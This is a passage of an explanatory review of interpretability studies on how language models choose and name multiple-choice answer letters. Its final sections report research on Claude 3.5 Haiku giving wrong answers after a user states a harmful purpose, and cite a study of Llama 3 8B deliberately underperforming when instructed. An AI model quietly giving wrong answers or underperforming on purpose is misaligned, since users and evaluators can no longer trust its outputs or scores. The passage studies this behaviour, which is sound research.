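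Smaller models also make the work much faster. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper by Lieberum and colleagues and shared it on LessWrong, called the search for the circuit "a many month manual slog". He felt somewhat more confident that researchers could study the same problems in small models, since the methods had worked at 70 billion parameters and the features were messy there too.

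## Olmo, Llama and Qwen: the layers that choose and promote a letter

Wiegreffe and colleagues searched for the layers that produce the answer letter in three open models from 2024: Olmo 0724 7B Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from Meta, and Qwen 2.5 1.5B from Alibaba. ("Instruct" means the model was trained further to follow instructions.) The largest is about a ninth the size of Chinchilla. Olmo and Llama have 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and Qwen has 28 layers with 12 heads each. Because the models are open, the team could compare several models and tasks. Olmo's developers also publish copies of the model from different stages of training, so the team could look for when Olmo learns to answer by letter.

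### Three tasks and twelve versions of each question

The team took 1,000 questions from MMLU and 1,000 from HellaSwag, a commonsense benchmark in which the model picks the best continuation of a short text. They also built their own task, Colors, which includes the corn question. Each of its 105 test questions states the colour of something and then asks for that colour, so the model needs no outside knowledge. The options are the right colour and three wrong ones drawn at random. In the main experiments, three solved examples came before each question.

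Each of the 105 questions appears in twelve versions, which combine four positions for the right answer with three sets of symbols, for a total of 1,260 prompts. A high score on all of them rules out a fixed preference for one letter or position. It also shows that the model can handle labels other than A, B, C and D, because the team reported each model's worst result among the three sets. The test could still miss a milder preference that matters only when the model is unsure.

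Several models scored at or near 100% on Colors and much lower on the other two tasks. The team used only the best model from each family for the experiments on internal activations. All three scored more than 20 percentage points above chance on every task.

### Layer 24 switches the answer

For the main patching experiment, the team paired two versions of the same question, such as the corn question with yellow listed first (answer A) and with it listed second (answer B). They patched the residual stream at the final position from the B version into the A version, one layer at a time.

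In Olmo, patches changed the answer from A to B only at layer 24 or later. The result was similar on HellaSwag, though layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect there, and it depended little on which two places the team swapped. The decisive layers were different in Llama and Qwen, but in each model they stayed largely the same from task to task. Across the three models, one to three layers were responsible.

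The patch changes only the final position. Everywhere else, the prompt still has yellow in first place, and later layers can attend to it there. After a patch at layer 23, the model attends to the original options and returns to A. After a patch at layer 24, no later layer undoes the change, although those layers could still attend to the original options. So whatever layer 24 adds at the final position determines the answer.

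The experiment shows when the final position receives information about the right option's place or letter. Olmo could have identified the right option much earlier than layer 24, at the final position or another one. Patching misses whatever is the same in both versions, so if the final position already held the word "yellow" after layer 15, for example, the experiment would not reveal it.

The team then patched smaller parts of the model on HellaSwag questions. Replacing only the output of layer 24's attention heads was enough to produce the effect, while the layer's MLP contributed little. Next, they patched each of the 320 heads in the last ten layers separately and traced layer 24's effect to a single head.

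### Why the logit lens shows later layers

Under the logit lens, the right letter's score in the same model rises most at layers 26 and 29, several layers after the answer is settled in the patching experiment. The two results are compatible because the methods detect different things.

For the letter B, the lens computes

$$\text{logit}_B = w_B \cdot x$$

where $x$ is the rescaled residual stream and $w_B$ is the row of the output matrix that belongs to B. It therefore detects only the part of the stream that points along $w_B$. Suppose layer 24 writes a vector $u$ that encodes "the second option", and that $w_B \cdot u = 0$. The lens then shows no change at layer 24. But a head in layer 26 can turn $u$ into a query that matches the key at B, copy the letter from there, and write a vector $v$ with $w_B \cdot v = 3$. Now the lens shows B's logit rising by 3. If a researcher replaces $u$ with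 the vector for "the first option", the head in layer 26 fetches A instead. Patching thus detects $u$ even though $u$ has no direct effect on any letter's score.

The numbers in this example are invented, but Wiegreffe and colleagues similarly suggest that the model needs a couple of layers to turn the information from layer 24 into higher scores for a letter. Chinchilla's content gatherers also had their effect through later heads.

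In the lens, layer 31, Olmo's last, raises the logits of all tokens together, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. When the prompt includes the three solved examples, layers 29 to 31 also raise the scores of all four letters, and the predicted letter ends up far above every other token, with nearly all of the probability. Without the examples, Olmo's accuracy is similar, but the predicted letter does not gain such a large lead. The examples seem to help mostly by making it clear that the next token should be an option letter.

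### MLPs raise every letter, and attention separates them

Layer 29's attention heads and MLP both add a lot to the right letter's logit. But the MLPs raise the logits of all four letters by about the same amount, so they hardly change the gap between the right letter and the best wrong one. The attention heads of layers 26, 27 and 29 widen that gap.

To identify which symbol stands in front of the second option, the model has to use information from an earlier position. Only attention can do that, because an MLP can only process what is already at its own position. Attention has this role even though it has fewer parameters than the MLP. In each Olmo layer, the attention heads together have about 67 million and the MLP has about 135 million.

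In each layer, only one to four of the 32 heads added a noticeable amount to any option letter. Mostly the same heads also favoured the right letter over the wrong ones, and some did so only for particular letters. The pattern was similar in Qwen, and Chinchilla also had both kinds of head.

The MLP results agree less well with those from Chinchilla, where most of the important MLPs favoured one or two letters. Wiegreffe's team projected the output of each MLP as a whole and averaged over many questions. If one neuron adds 1 to the logit of B and another subtracts 1, the sum is zero and the layer appears neutral between the letters. So even when the averages are similar for every letter, individual neurons may still favour particular letters.

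### A place in the list or a letter?

As with Chinchilla, the patch between A and B cannot separate "the second option" from "the letter B". The team therefore kept the right option in the same place and changed the symbols. For example, if yellow is the right option and comes second in both prompts, the answer is B in one prompt and 2 in the other.

| What differs between the two prompts | Olmo layer from which the patch decides the answer |
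|---|---|
| Place of the right option, with the same letters | 24 |
| A/B/C/D in one prompt, 1/2/3/4 in the other | 29 |
| A/B/C/D in one prompt, random letters in the other | 29 |

Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may carry the option's place in the list and layer 29 the symbol at that place. This would explain the first two rows of the table. A patch at layer 24 would pass "second option" to the later layers. If the prompt labels its options with numbers, those layers look up the second label and still output 2. By layer 29, the stream contains the symbol itself, so a patch there carries B into a prompt that has no B.

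If this is right, the head in layer 24 works more like the heads that Sun and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, which pass on the option's identity, than like Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, which copy the letter itself. Its attention pattern would be a good further test. A head that passes on the option's identity should attend mostly to the option's text or the end of its line, while a head that copies the letter should attend to the letter.

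### Letters that are not in the prompt

Suppose the options of the corn question have the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X. In the middle layers of Olmo and Qwen, the logit lens gives noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, although none of them labels an option anywhere in the prompt, including the solved examples. The scores then switch abruptly to the letters that do label options, at layer 29 of 32 in Olmo and layer 23 of 28 in Qwen. The team found the same pattern with another random set, O/E/B/P. With the numbers 1 to 4, the scores of A to D stayed negligible. The team did not report a late switch for Llama.

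In nearly all the multiple-choice questions in a model's training data, the second option is B, so the vector for "second option" may have come to overlap with the output vector for B. The lens would then show some probability for B even if no later layer used it, so the lens can't establish that the models first choose B and then switch to the correct letter. Chinchilla's correct-letter heads also mixed an option's place in the list with the identity of its usual letter, which fits this explanation.

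Patching confirms that the unusual letter becomes decisive late, at layer 29, but it does not test whether the earlier scores for A to D influence the output. A researcher could test that by removing the direction for B from the stream at, say, layer 27 and checking whether the model still outputs Z.

The team suggests that the late switch could explain why some models struggle with unusual labels. This seems plausible, because a model that switches to the symbol in its last few layers has few layers left to correct an error. But the team made these plots only from questions the models answered correctly. If a failed switch causes errors, the scores of A to D should stay high in the last layers when a model gets a question with unusual labels wrong, and nobody has yet shown that they do.

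*Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) provides some related evidence from Qwen2.5-VL answering multiple-choice questions about pictures. The paper ranks the model's attention heads by how they attend to the option labels, using several sets of labels. Four heads were in the top ten for every set, but the strength of their attention varied with the labels. So the model seems to use some of the same heads for familiar and unfamiliar labels, but with better results for some labels than others.

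### When the skill appears in training

The team also tested the Olmo base model, which has had no instruction training, on Colors at different stages of its training. Its accuracy went from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, out of about 652,000. For four of the saved copies they also examined the scores inside the model:

| Training steps | Accuracy on Colors |
|---|---|
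| 50,000 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 200,000 | 81% |
| About 652,000 (final) | 100% |

The drop to 81% shows that the skill was not yet stable at 200,000 steps. The likely reason is that the right letter's lead was still small. Under the logit lens, the right letter usually had the highest logit of the four at 100,000 and 200,000 steps, but only narrowly. The margin grew substantially with further training, until the model gave most of its probability to the right letter. A slight preference for A could overturn a lead of 0.2, for example, but not a lead of 5.

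Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, saw a similar transition on real questions. They tested an earlier 7-billion-parameter Olmo on MMLU throughout its training, both by letter and by scoring the text of each option separately. For about the first 400 billion training tokens, the model's accuracy by letter was no better than chance, while its accuracy by text was already above chance. Accuracy by letter then rose quickly and overtook accuracy by text, which levelled off. The model could therefore identify some correct answers before it could give their letters, as Lieberum and colleagues had suspected of the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

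### What a low benchmark score can mean

A simple calculation shows how much knowledge poor symbol binding can hide. Suppose a model knows the answer to 60% of the questions and guesses on the rest. If it always outputs the letter it intends, it gets $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.7$, or 70%. If it manages the letter on only a fraction $s$ of the questions and outputs a random one otherwise, its accuracy is

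$$0.7\,s + 0.25\,(1 - s)$$

At $s = 0.5$ that gives 47.5%, and at $s = 0$ it gives 25%, the same as for a model that knows nothing.

Colors gives a rough estimate of $s$. The final Olmo base model scored 100% on Colors, 53% on MMLU and 39% on HellaSwag, so its errors on MMLU and HellaSwag probably come more from difficulty with the questions than from difficulty with the letters. At 50,000 steps, the model's score on any letter-based benchmark would have been almost no evidence of what it knew.

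A weakness of the estimate is that it relies on Colors, where the options are single words and the right one repeats a word from the prompt. A model might match letters to option texts perfectly there and still make mistakes when the options are long sentences and two of them seem plausible. In the final Olmo base model, the margins between letters were smaller on MMLU and HellaSwag than on Colors, even for questions it got right. The model may have been less sure of the answer or less able to turn it into a letter, and the margins alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

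Gu and colleagues recommend scoring a model both by letter and by option text, and keeping the better result. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the weakest eight of the 15 models they tested scored close to chance by letter but above chance by option text. Strong models score higher by letter. Llama 3 70B, for example, got 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by text.

*OPEN-1B* (2026) shows that the problem persists. It lists OLMo 2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, at 26.9% on MMLU by letter after 4 trillion tokens of training. In tests by Gu and colleagues, an older Olmo of about the same size scored 33.4% by option text. The newer model's lower score is more likely due to the difference in format than to the model knowing less. The 26.9% score also shows that a large amount of training text is not enough by itself for a model to answer by letter, since the 7-billion-parameter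 Olmo had begun to do so after a tenth as much.

The content of the training text seems to matter a great deal. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With the same training compute, models from after November 2023 beat older ones on MMLU by about 7 points. They then trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice examples from other benchmarks. The gap shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant, and older models often rose from chance to more than ten points above it.

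The extra training probably helped the older models mainly by teaching them the format, rather than facts. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues scored them by option text. When they rewrote the same questions with lettered options, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. The questions required the same knowledge in both versions, so the newer models must have been better at the format. If a model scores at chance by letter, its score after brief training on multiple-choice questions may therefore measure its knowledge better than its original score.

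### Correct answers, one position and older models

The patching experiments and most of the logit lens plots leave out questions the models answered incorrectly, which make up a large part of MMLU and HellaSwag. As with Chinchilla, the results therefore don't show whether a wrong letter comes from selecting the wrong option or from fetching the wrong letter for the right option.

All the interventions were also at the final position, so they can show at which layer the decisive information arrives there, but not where it comes from. In other models, Wong and colleagues could read the winning option's place in the list as soon as the options ended. Olmo's layer 24 may therefore only collect a choice that the model has already made at an earlier position, so "choose" describes the layer's role only loosely.

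The team patched one component at a time, so the single head in layer 24 could work with other components that only a joint patch would reveal.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes successors with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The strongest, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, scores 86.4% on MMLU, but it writes out its reasoning before it answers, so its final letter may depend mostly on that reasoning. The Instruct versions answer without it and would be closer to the models in the study. Ettinger and colleagues also released the training data and copies of the models saved during training, which would let researchers check which kinds of text a model has read by the time it learns to answer by letter.

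## Llama 3.2 and Qwen3: choosing an option before naming its letter

In Olmo, the decisive information reached the final position at layer 24, but the model may have selected an option earlier in the prompt, for example at the line break after the last option. Wong and colleagues looked for such an early choice in two open models, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct (28 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). They conclude that the models first select an option by its place in the list and find its letter only just before outputting it.

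Their experiments build on research into how language models keep track of which items in a text belong together.

### Binding IDs and ordering IDs

Suppose a prompt states that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and then asks where Bob lives. Nothing in the training data pairs this Bob with Thailand, so the model has to record the pair in its activations as it reads. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, propose that it gives both members of a pair matching markers, which they call a binding ID. In their account, the model simply adds a marker to its vector for each item:

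$$z_{\text{Bob}} = f(\text{Bob}) + b_E(2), \qquad z_{\text{Thailand}} = f(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(2)$$

Here $f$ gives the vector for the item itself, $b_E(2)$ marks a name as belonging to the second pair, and $b_A(2)$ does the same for a country. To answer the question, the model selects the country whose marker matches Bob's.

To test this, they swapped the markers of the two countries in LLaMA 30B, which should move Alice to Bangkok and Bob to Paris. Accuracy on the original questions fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the markers of the names had the same effect. When they swapped both, the changes cancelled out and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

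Multiple-choice questions were an exception. The prompt listed two lettered options, "Negative" and "Positive", and then gave a film review to classify. Feng and Steinhardt used Tulu 13B, a LLaMA model with instruction training, because LLaMA 30B could not do the task in this order. They took two prompts that differed only in which letter preceded which word, and copied the activations at the end of each option from one prompt to the other. The tokens at those positions, the option's text and its place in the list were the same in both prompts. If the model used binding IDs, this should have changed nothing, but the model switched almost completely to the other prompt's letters. The end of each option must therefore hold the letter together with the text, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. Causal masking allows this because the letter comes before the text.

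In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave Llama 2 7B prompts that placed seven objects in seven boxes, starting for example with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and then asked what one of the boxes contained. In the model's middle layers, they found a direction along which the boxes line up in the order the prompt mentions them. They call a box's place in this order its ordering ID. When they moved the vector for Box Z one step along this direction, the model typically answered "stone" instead of "coffee", and after two steps it typically answered "map", although it sometimes repeated or skipped an object.

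Adding filler words at the start of the prompt moved every box to a later token position but hardly changed its value along this direction, so the direction encodes a box's place in the list rather than its token position. The direction also appeared when the text mentioned objects and boxes without saying which object was in which box, so it encodes order more than pairings. Dai and colleagues edited only the box's name in the question, so their study does not explain how the model computes the order while reading the list.

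Retrieval by place works less well in long lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour in the middle of a list of 20 groups, where the model relied more on the items themselves. A list of four options is much closer in length to the lists of two or three groups where earlier research found that place explains retrieval well. Mueller and colleagues also report evidence in *MIB* that models use an option's place to find its letter.

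### A score at the end of each option

Wong and colleagues used 2,365 four-option questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They also used a version of the Colors task that names no object, so that the model cannot answer from memory. A typical Colors question states "This object is white" and asks for the object's colour. All prompts ended with "Answer: (".

They first trained a probe on the residual stream at the line break after each option, to tell right options from wrong ones:

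$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot r + b)$$

Here $r$ is the vector at the line break, $w$ and $b$ are the probe's learned weights, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The weights are the same for all four options, so their scores, $w \cdot r$, can be compared. For each new question, the researchers took the option with the highest score as the probe's answer. The probe did poorly in early layers, improved through the middle layers and stayed accurate through the last layer.

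The probe was trained on ARC-Easy because, in the colour task, a probe could succeed just by detecting whether the option's word had already appeared in the prompt. Repeated words are a much poorer guide on ARC-Easy's science questions. Without further training, the probe picked the right option for every colour question from layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen. So the two kinds of question share a direction that ranks options.

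It is less clear whether "right" means the correct answer or the one the model chose. Wong and colleagues define the label as the correct option, but elsewhere they describe it as the option the model will select, and in one place they equate the two. The difference hardly matters for colour questions. But when the model gets a science question wrong, a probe that finds the correct answer would show that the model has information it fails to use, while a probe that finds the model's choice would only predict the error. The formal definitions suggest that "right" means the correct answer, but the study doesn't report separate results for questions the model got wrong.

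Tulchinskii and colleagues have better evidence on errors. They took the query of a single attention head at the final position, computed its dot product with the head's key at the line break after each option, and chose the option with the highest value. They used 5% of the questions to pick the head and tested it on the rest. Without solved examples in the prompt, this method beat the letters LLaMA 2 7B output by 7% to 16% on four benchmarks. On questions that only required finding a given word among the options, the gain was almost 60%. The successful heads were in the middle layers, so the model often seems to represent a good choice there and then output a different letter. But the team selected the heads for their accuracy, which does not show that the model relies on them when it answers.

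### The relabelling test

Next, Wong and colleagues trained a four-way probe to predict which of the options A to D is correct. They read the residual stream at the line break after the last option and at each token of "Answer: (". The probe was already accurate in the middle layers at the line break, but at the tokens of "Answer: (" its accuracy stayed low until the later layers, where it rose sharply.

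In ordinary prompts, a probe that outputs B may be reading either the place or the letter. To separate them, the researchers kept the options in order, shuffled the letters, and applied the probe without retraining it. In the corn question, for example, the shuffled list might be:

C. grey
D. yellow
A. blue
B. pink

Yellow is still the second option, but the model should now output D. A probe based on the option's position will output B, as it did for the second option during training, while one based on its letter will output D.

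The researchers scored the probe's outputs on shuffled ARC-Easy questions by the option's place in the list and by its letter. At the end of the options, the probe did well in the middle layers when scored by place but failed in every layer when scored by letter. Near the output the result reversed, and the probe's accuracy by letter was close to 100% in the late layers. Wong and colleagues therefore describe a two-stage process in which the model selects a place in the list as soon as it has read the options, then converts that place to a letter when it is about to answer.

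The test shows only which cue the probe learned to use. Place and letter always agreed in the training prompts, so the probe could score well by learning just one of them. The vector at the end of the options could still contain the right letter in a form that is weaker or harder for the probe to use. A second probe, trained on prompts with shuffled letters, would be a fairer test of whether the letter is available that early.

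The two models represent the list of options slightly differently. In both, the vectors at the option letters cluster by place in the list. Shuffling the letters changed this arrangement a lot in Qwen but less in Llama, so Qwen seems to mix an option's place with the alphabetical order of its letter, much as Chinchilla's correct-letter heads did.

### Which signals change the answer

To find out whether the models use these signals, Wong and colleagues edited them. They compared a clean prompt with a counterfactual one in which the right option had exchanged either its letter or its text with another option. If yellow exchanges with grey, the first two lines look like this:

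| Clean (answer B) | Moved letter (answer A) | Moved text (answer A) |
|---|---|---|
| A. grey | B. grey | A. yellow |
| B. yellow | A. yellow | B. grey |

They ran the model on the counterfactual prompt and replaced only the option's score at the line break, leaving the rest of the vector alone:

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r + (s_{\text{clean}} - s)\,w$$

Here $s$ is the score in the counterfactual run, $s_{\text{clean}}$ is the score in the clean run, and $w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. If an option scores 2 in the clean run and −1 in the counterfactual run, the patch adds $3w$.

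There are two ways to decide which clean score goes where. Matching by text gives yellow the score that yellow had in the clean run. Matching by letter gives option B the score that option B had. For comparison, the team also replaced the whole vector at the line break. The faithfulness values show how far each patch moved the model back towards the clean answer, B:

| Patch | Llama, moved letter | Llama, moved text | Qwen, moved letter | Qwen, moved text |
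|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only, matched by text | −0.01 | −0.281 | 0.047 | −0.003 |
| Score only, matched by letter | 0.870 | 0.747 | 0.450 | 0.380 |
| Whole vector, matched by text | 1.02 | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.713 |
| Whole vector, matched by letter | 0.937 | 0.178 | 0.717 | 0.910 |

The contrast between the first two rows, which Wong and colleagues take as a sign that the score is tied to the option's letter, has a simpler explanation. Yellow is the right answer in both prompts, so its score should be high in both, and matching by text replaces one high score with another, which can't do much. Matching by letter gives yellow's high score to grey, the wrong option, which has the letter B. The model then moves towards B, as expected if it outputs the letter of the highest-scoring option. On this reading, the direction encodes only how good an option is, and the 0.870 for Llama is fairly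 strong evidence that the model uses it.

In the moved-letter prompts, the whole-vector patch that matches options by text copies the vector after "B. yellow" to the line break after "A. yellow", and does the same for grey. The options' words and positions are the same and only their letters differ, yet the patch fully restores B in Llama and mostly restores it in Qwen. The line break must therefore already hold the option's own letter, as in Feng and Steinhardt's film-review test. Late in processing, the model probably copies the selected option's letter to the final position, rather than linking that letter to its text for the first time. The heads that Sun and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, which attend to these line breaks, could do this copying.

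Llama's 0.178 is harder to explain. Replacing the whole vector also replaces the score, so it should work at least as well as replacing the score alone, which reached 0.747. Wong and colleagues suggest that the new vector clashes with the unchanged text around it. They may be right, but Qwen reached 0.910 and shows no such problem.

The team also patched the directions that the four-way probe uses. Patching them at the end of the options had a negligible effect on the answer, but patching them at the opening bracket, the last token of the prompt, had a large one, with faithfulness above 1. The large effect is expected, because the model outputs the letter from that position.

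The more important result is that patching at the end of the options did almost nothing, even when the text moved. When the letters move, yellow is second in both prompts, so a signal for its place would be the same in both and the patch would have nothing to restore. But when the text moves, the right option changes places, so that signal would differ and the patch could restore it. The early "decision" can therefore be read, but Wong and colleagues have not shown that it controls the answer.

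They haven't shown that it is irrelevant either. After the patch, later positions can still read the unchanged line breaks after the other options and repeat the comparison, as Olmo returned to its original answer after a patch at layer 23. But the models may not need an early decision. The final position could compare the four scores directly, and the information about the winner at the end of the options could be a by-product.

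### The case against correct-answer features

Researchers call a signal like this score a correct-answer feature, meaning a direction that is active at the end of an option when the model treats that option as correct. Several groups have reported such features, including Anthropic researchers writing about Claude 3.5 Haiku in the Transformer Circuits Thread. The 2026 LessWrong post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* argues that these features can't be the main way models answer multiple-choice questions.

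The first part of the argument is theoretical. Suppose a question asks which of two hands wins at rock-paper-scissors, and the first option is rock. Rock beats scissors but loses to paper, and the model has not read the second option yet, so no value of the feature at the end of the first option would be right in both cases.

Rock-paper-scissors is a good example because the model can't answer by giving each hand a fixed score and comparing the scores at the end. Each hand beats one of the others and loses to the other, and no set of fixed scores can produce that pattern. If the question were which number is largest, the model could use scores that grow with the number.

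But a model could solve the two-option version using only a feature on the second option. By the end of that option it has read both hands, and if the second one loses, the first must win. The example therefore refutes the idea that models judge every option correctly as they reach it, but not the idea that they form a judgement once they have read enough to decide.

A prompt can also put the question after the options, so the model cannot evaluate any option while processing the list. If models relied mainly on correct-answer features, they should fail on such prompts or use a different mechanism.

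### Options before the question

To test this, the author of the LessWrong post chose three pairs of a Llama 3 model and a task for which accuracy was at least 90% in both orders:

- Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on ARC-Easy
- Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on choosing the word that fits a definition
- Llama 3.2 3B on finding a given word among the options

For each pair and each order, the author computed every attention head's direct effect on the correct letter, as Lieberum and colleagues had done for Chinchilla, and kept the strongest heads that together made up 80% of the total. In both orders, the top heads were the same and ranked the same, and very few heads appeared in only one list. Since correct-answer features can't work when the options come first, the author infers that the models mainly use some other mechanism in both orders.

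This evidence is limited because direct effects identify only the heads that write to the output. In the corn question, suppose an output head receives the information "second option" at the final position and retrieves the letter B. That information could come from the scores at the line breaks when the question comes first, and from a comparison at the end of the prompt between the question and each option's text when the options come first. The output head would do the same thing in both cases, so it would appear in both lists. The author concedes that a circuit with correct-answer features might work through indirect effects or share its heads with the other circuit.

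Chinchilla's circuit has this structure. Its correct-letter heads write the letter, but they depend on content gatherers that may have little direct effect themselves. If Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 selected an option differently in the two orders, the difference could be entirely in such earlier heads.

The choice of models also favours the author's conclusion. A model that depended heavily on correct-answer features would do badly when the options come first, and the 90% threshold would exclude it. On ARC-Easy, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct dropped only from 98.6% to 91.8%, but Llama 3.1 8B fell from 91.6% to 55.2% and so did not qualify. The author regards the loss as small for most models. The 8B model's large drop could mean that it has to evaluate the options as it processes them, or just that it handles the unusual order poorly.

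Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tried to separate such explanations in reading comprehension. They tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on questions about a passage. The question always came before the options, and the passage came either first or last in the prompt. Average accuracy was 69.3% with the passage first and 54.5% with it last, hardly better than with no passage.

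Unfamiliarity with the passage-last order explained little of the gap, since five solved examples in that order raised accuracy by only 3.1%. The models could also repeat the options accurately when prompted, so the gap did not come from losing that information. The gap almost disappeared in models without causal masking, where the option positions can attend to a passage that comes later.

Ok and Lee then blocked attention from the options to the passage in prompts that put the passage first, and accuracy fell to 42.5%. In prompts that put the passage last, they replaced the vectors at the options with those from a passage-first run, and accuracy rose by 6 points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. So in these models, computation at the option positions affects the answer when it can use the passage.

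The drop to 42.5% probably overstates this. Accuracy fell below its level with the passage last, even though the question still came after the passage and could pass some of the passage's content on to the options. Part of the loss may come from putting the model in a state that doesn't occur in normal use. The replaced vectors also contain everything the options picked up from the passage, so the 6-point gain can't be attributed specifically to a correct-answer feature.

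Differences between the tasks may explain much of the apparent disagreement with the LessWrong post. To find a given word among four options, the final position only has to match that word against four short texts, and the letter is stored close to the matching one. A question about a long passage may require much more computation for each option, and a model that can start only after reading all the options has fewer layers and positions left for that computation.

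Llama 3.2 3B Instruct would be a good model for a direct test, because Wong and colleagues and the LessWrong author both used it. A researcher could patch the score at the line breaks in prompts that put the question before the options, and then in prompts that put the options first. If the model uses a correct-answer feature whenever it can, the patch should change the answer when the question comes first and have little effect when the options come first, even if the same heads output the letter in both.

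## Claude 3.5 Haiku: how a stated harmful purpose leads to wrong answers

Anthropic researchers have also tested a correct-answer feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku by intervening on it. In later work, they used the same kind of feature to study why the model often gives the wrong letter when the user first states a harmful purpose. Both studies depend on a method for explaining why an attention head attends to one token rather than another.

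### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

An attention score is a single number, so it can show that a head favours option B but not why. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits the score into interpretable parts using sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, with only a few active at a time. Researchers usually label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

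The residual stream at the query position then becomes a sum of features $f_i$ with activations $a_i$, and the stream at the key position a sum of features $g_j$ with activations $c_j$. Multiplying out the two sums gives

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, c_j \left(f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j\right) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Here $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ combines the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. Each term in the sum corresponds to a pair of features, one from each position. The error terms contain what the autoencoders did not reconstruct. In many models the score also depends on the two tokens' positions in the prompt, which this simplified formula omits.

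Suppose a head has queries and keys with only two entries, and its matrices turn four features into these vectors:

| Feature | Side | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| An answer is needed | query | (2, 0) |
| Refusal | query | (0, 2) |
| Correct answer | key | (1.5, 0) |
| Harm | key | (0, −1) |

The dot product of "an answer is needed" and "correct answer" is $2 \times 1.5 + 0 \times 0 = 3$, so this pair raises the score by 3. The dot product of "refusal" and "harm" is $0 \times 0 + 2 \times (-1) = -2$, so this pair lowers it by 2. The other two pairs give 0. If all four features are active at strength 1, the head's score is 1, which the method breaks down into these two opposing influences.

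The method does not cover the softmax, which makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of other positions. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, but they have to look through them by hand to find out why a head did not attend to a token.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, also found interpretable parts in attention scores, but without a dictionary of features. They choose a property and, with everything else held fixed, compare how queries combine with keys that match them on that property and with keys that do not. The difference isolates the directions the head uses for the property. They checked this on small attention heads that they had trained on a task with two known properties. Swapping two items' keys along the directions for both properties moved all the attention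 from one item to the other. They then found such directions for categories and for binding in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Instruct. Researchers must choose the property in advance with this method, whereas a dictionary can reveal features nobody was looking for.

### The heads that select an answer

Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year World War II ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, and it answered B. Anthropic's earlier method for tracing circuits treated attention patterns as fixed, so it could show that the letter came from the token B but not why the model attended to that token.

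With the new method, the team found a fairly small set of heads that attend to the tokens of the 1945 option. A correct-answer feature on those tokens raises the heads' attention scores by interacting with both a query feature that is active when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question and the constant part of the query, which is present in any text. The heads are therefore always biased towards correct answers, and more strongly when the prompt calls for a letter.

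To test this, the team weakened the correct-answer feature on the 1945 option and, in further runs, added it to one of the wrong options. The model's answer shifted accordingly, which is good evidence that the feature influences which letter the model chooses, at least for this question. The test provides little evidence about prompts that list the options before the question, and the dispute over correct-answer features is partly about those prompts.

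The team could only partly explain how the model computes the feature. The model draws on features for the end of the war in the question and for 1945 in that context, but error terms hid the rest of the computation. A yes-or-no prompt about whether a banana is yellow was easier to explain. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. The pair of features for yellow and banana raises the attention score in the first group and lowers it in the second. When the researchers replaced yellow with red in these heads' queries, the answer changed from yes to no. They found no clear sign that the model first works out a banana's colour and then compares it with the one in the prompt, so a model may be able to judge an option correct without producing the answer itself.

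### A harmful purpose before the question

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used this method to study what they call harm pressure. They wrote 129 two-option questions and paired each with a statement that the user intends to do something harmful. In a made-up example of this style, the user threatens a neighbour's dog and then asks whether carrots or grapes are poisonous to dogs. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered every question correctly without the statements, but only 62 of 129 (48.1%) with them.

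With two options, guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that always identified the right option and then gave the other one would score 0%, so the average does not suggest that the model consistently withholds the right answer. The model may reverse its answer on about half of the questions and answer the rest normally, or the two options may be nearly tied on most questions, so that small differences decide the answer. It may also be that the model defaults to one letter.

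Some models favor certain answer positions when told to do badly. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) shows that Llama 3 8B, instructed to underperform on questions with ten options, mostly chose E and F. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points. Claude received no instruction to underperform, but the example shows why accuracy near chance needs a closer look. Asking each question again with the two options swapped would distinguish a preference for a letter from a preference against the right answer.

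Goel and colleagues considered three explanations for the drop. The statement might change which option the model represents as correct, a late layer might replace a correct selection with a wrong one, or features related to refusal might interfere with the selection itself.

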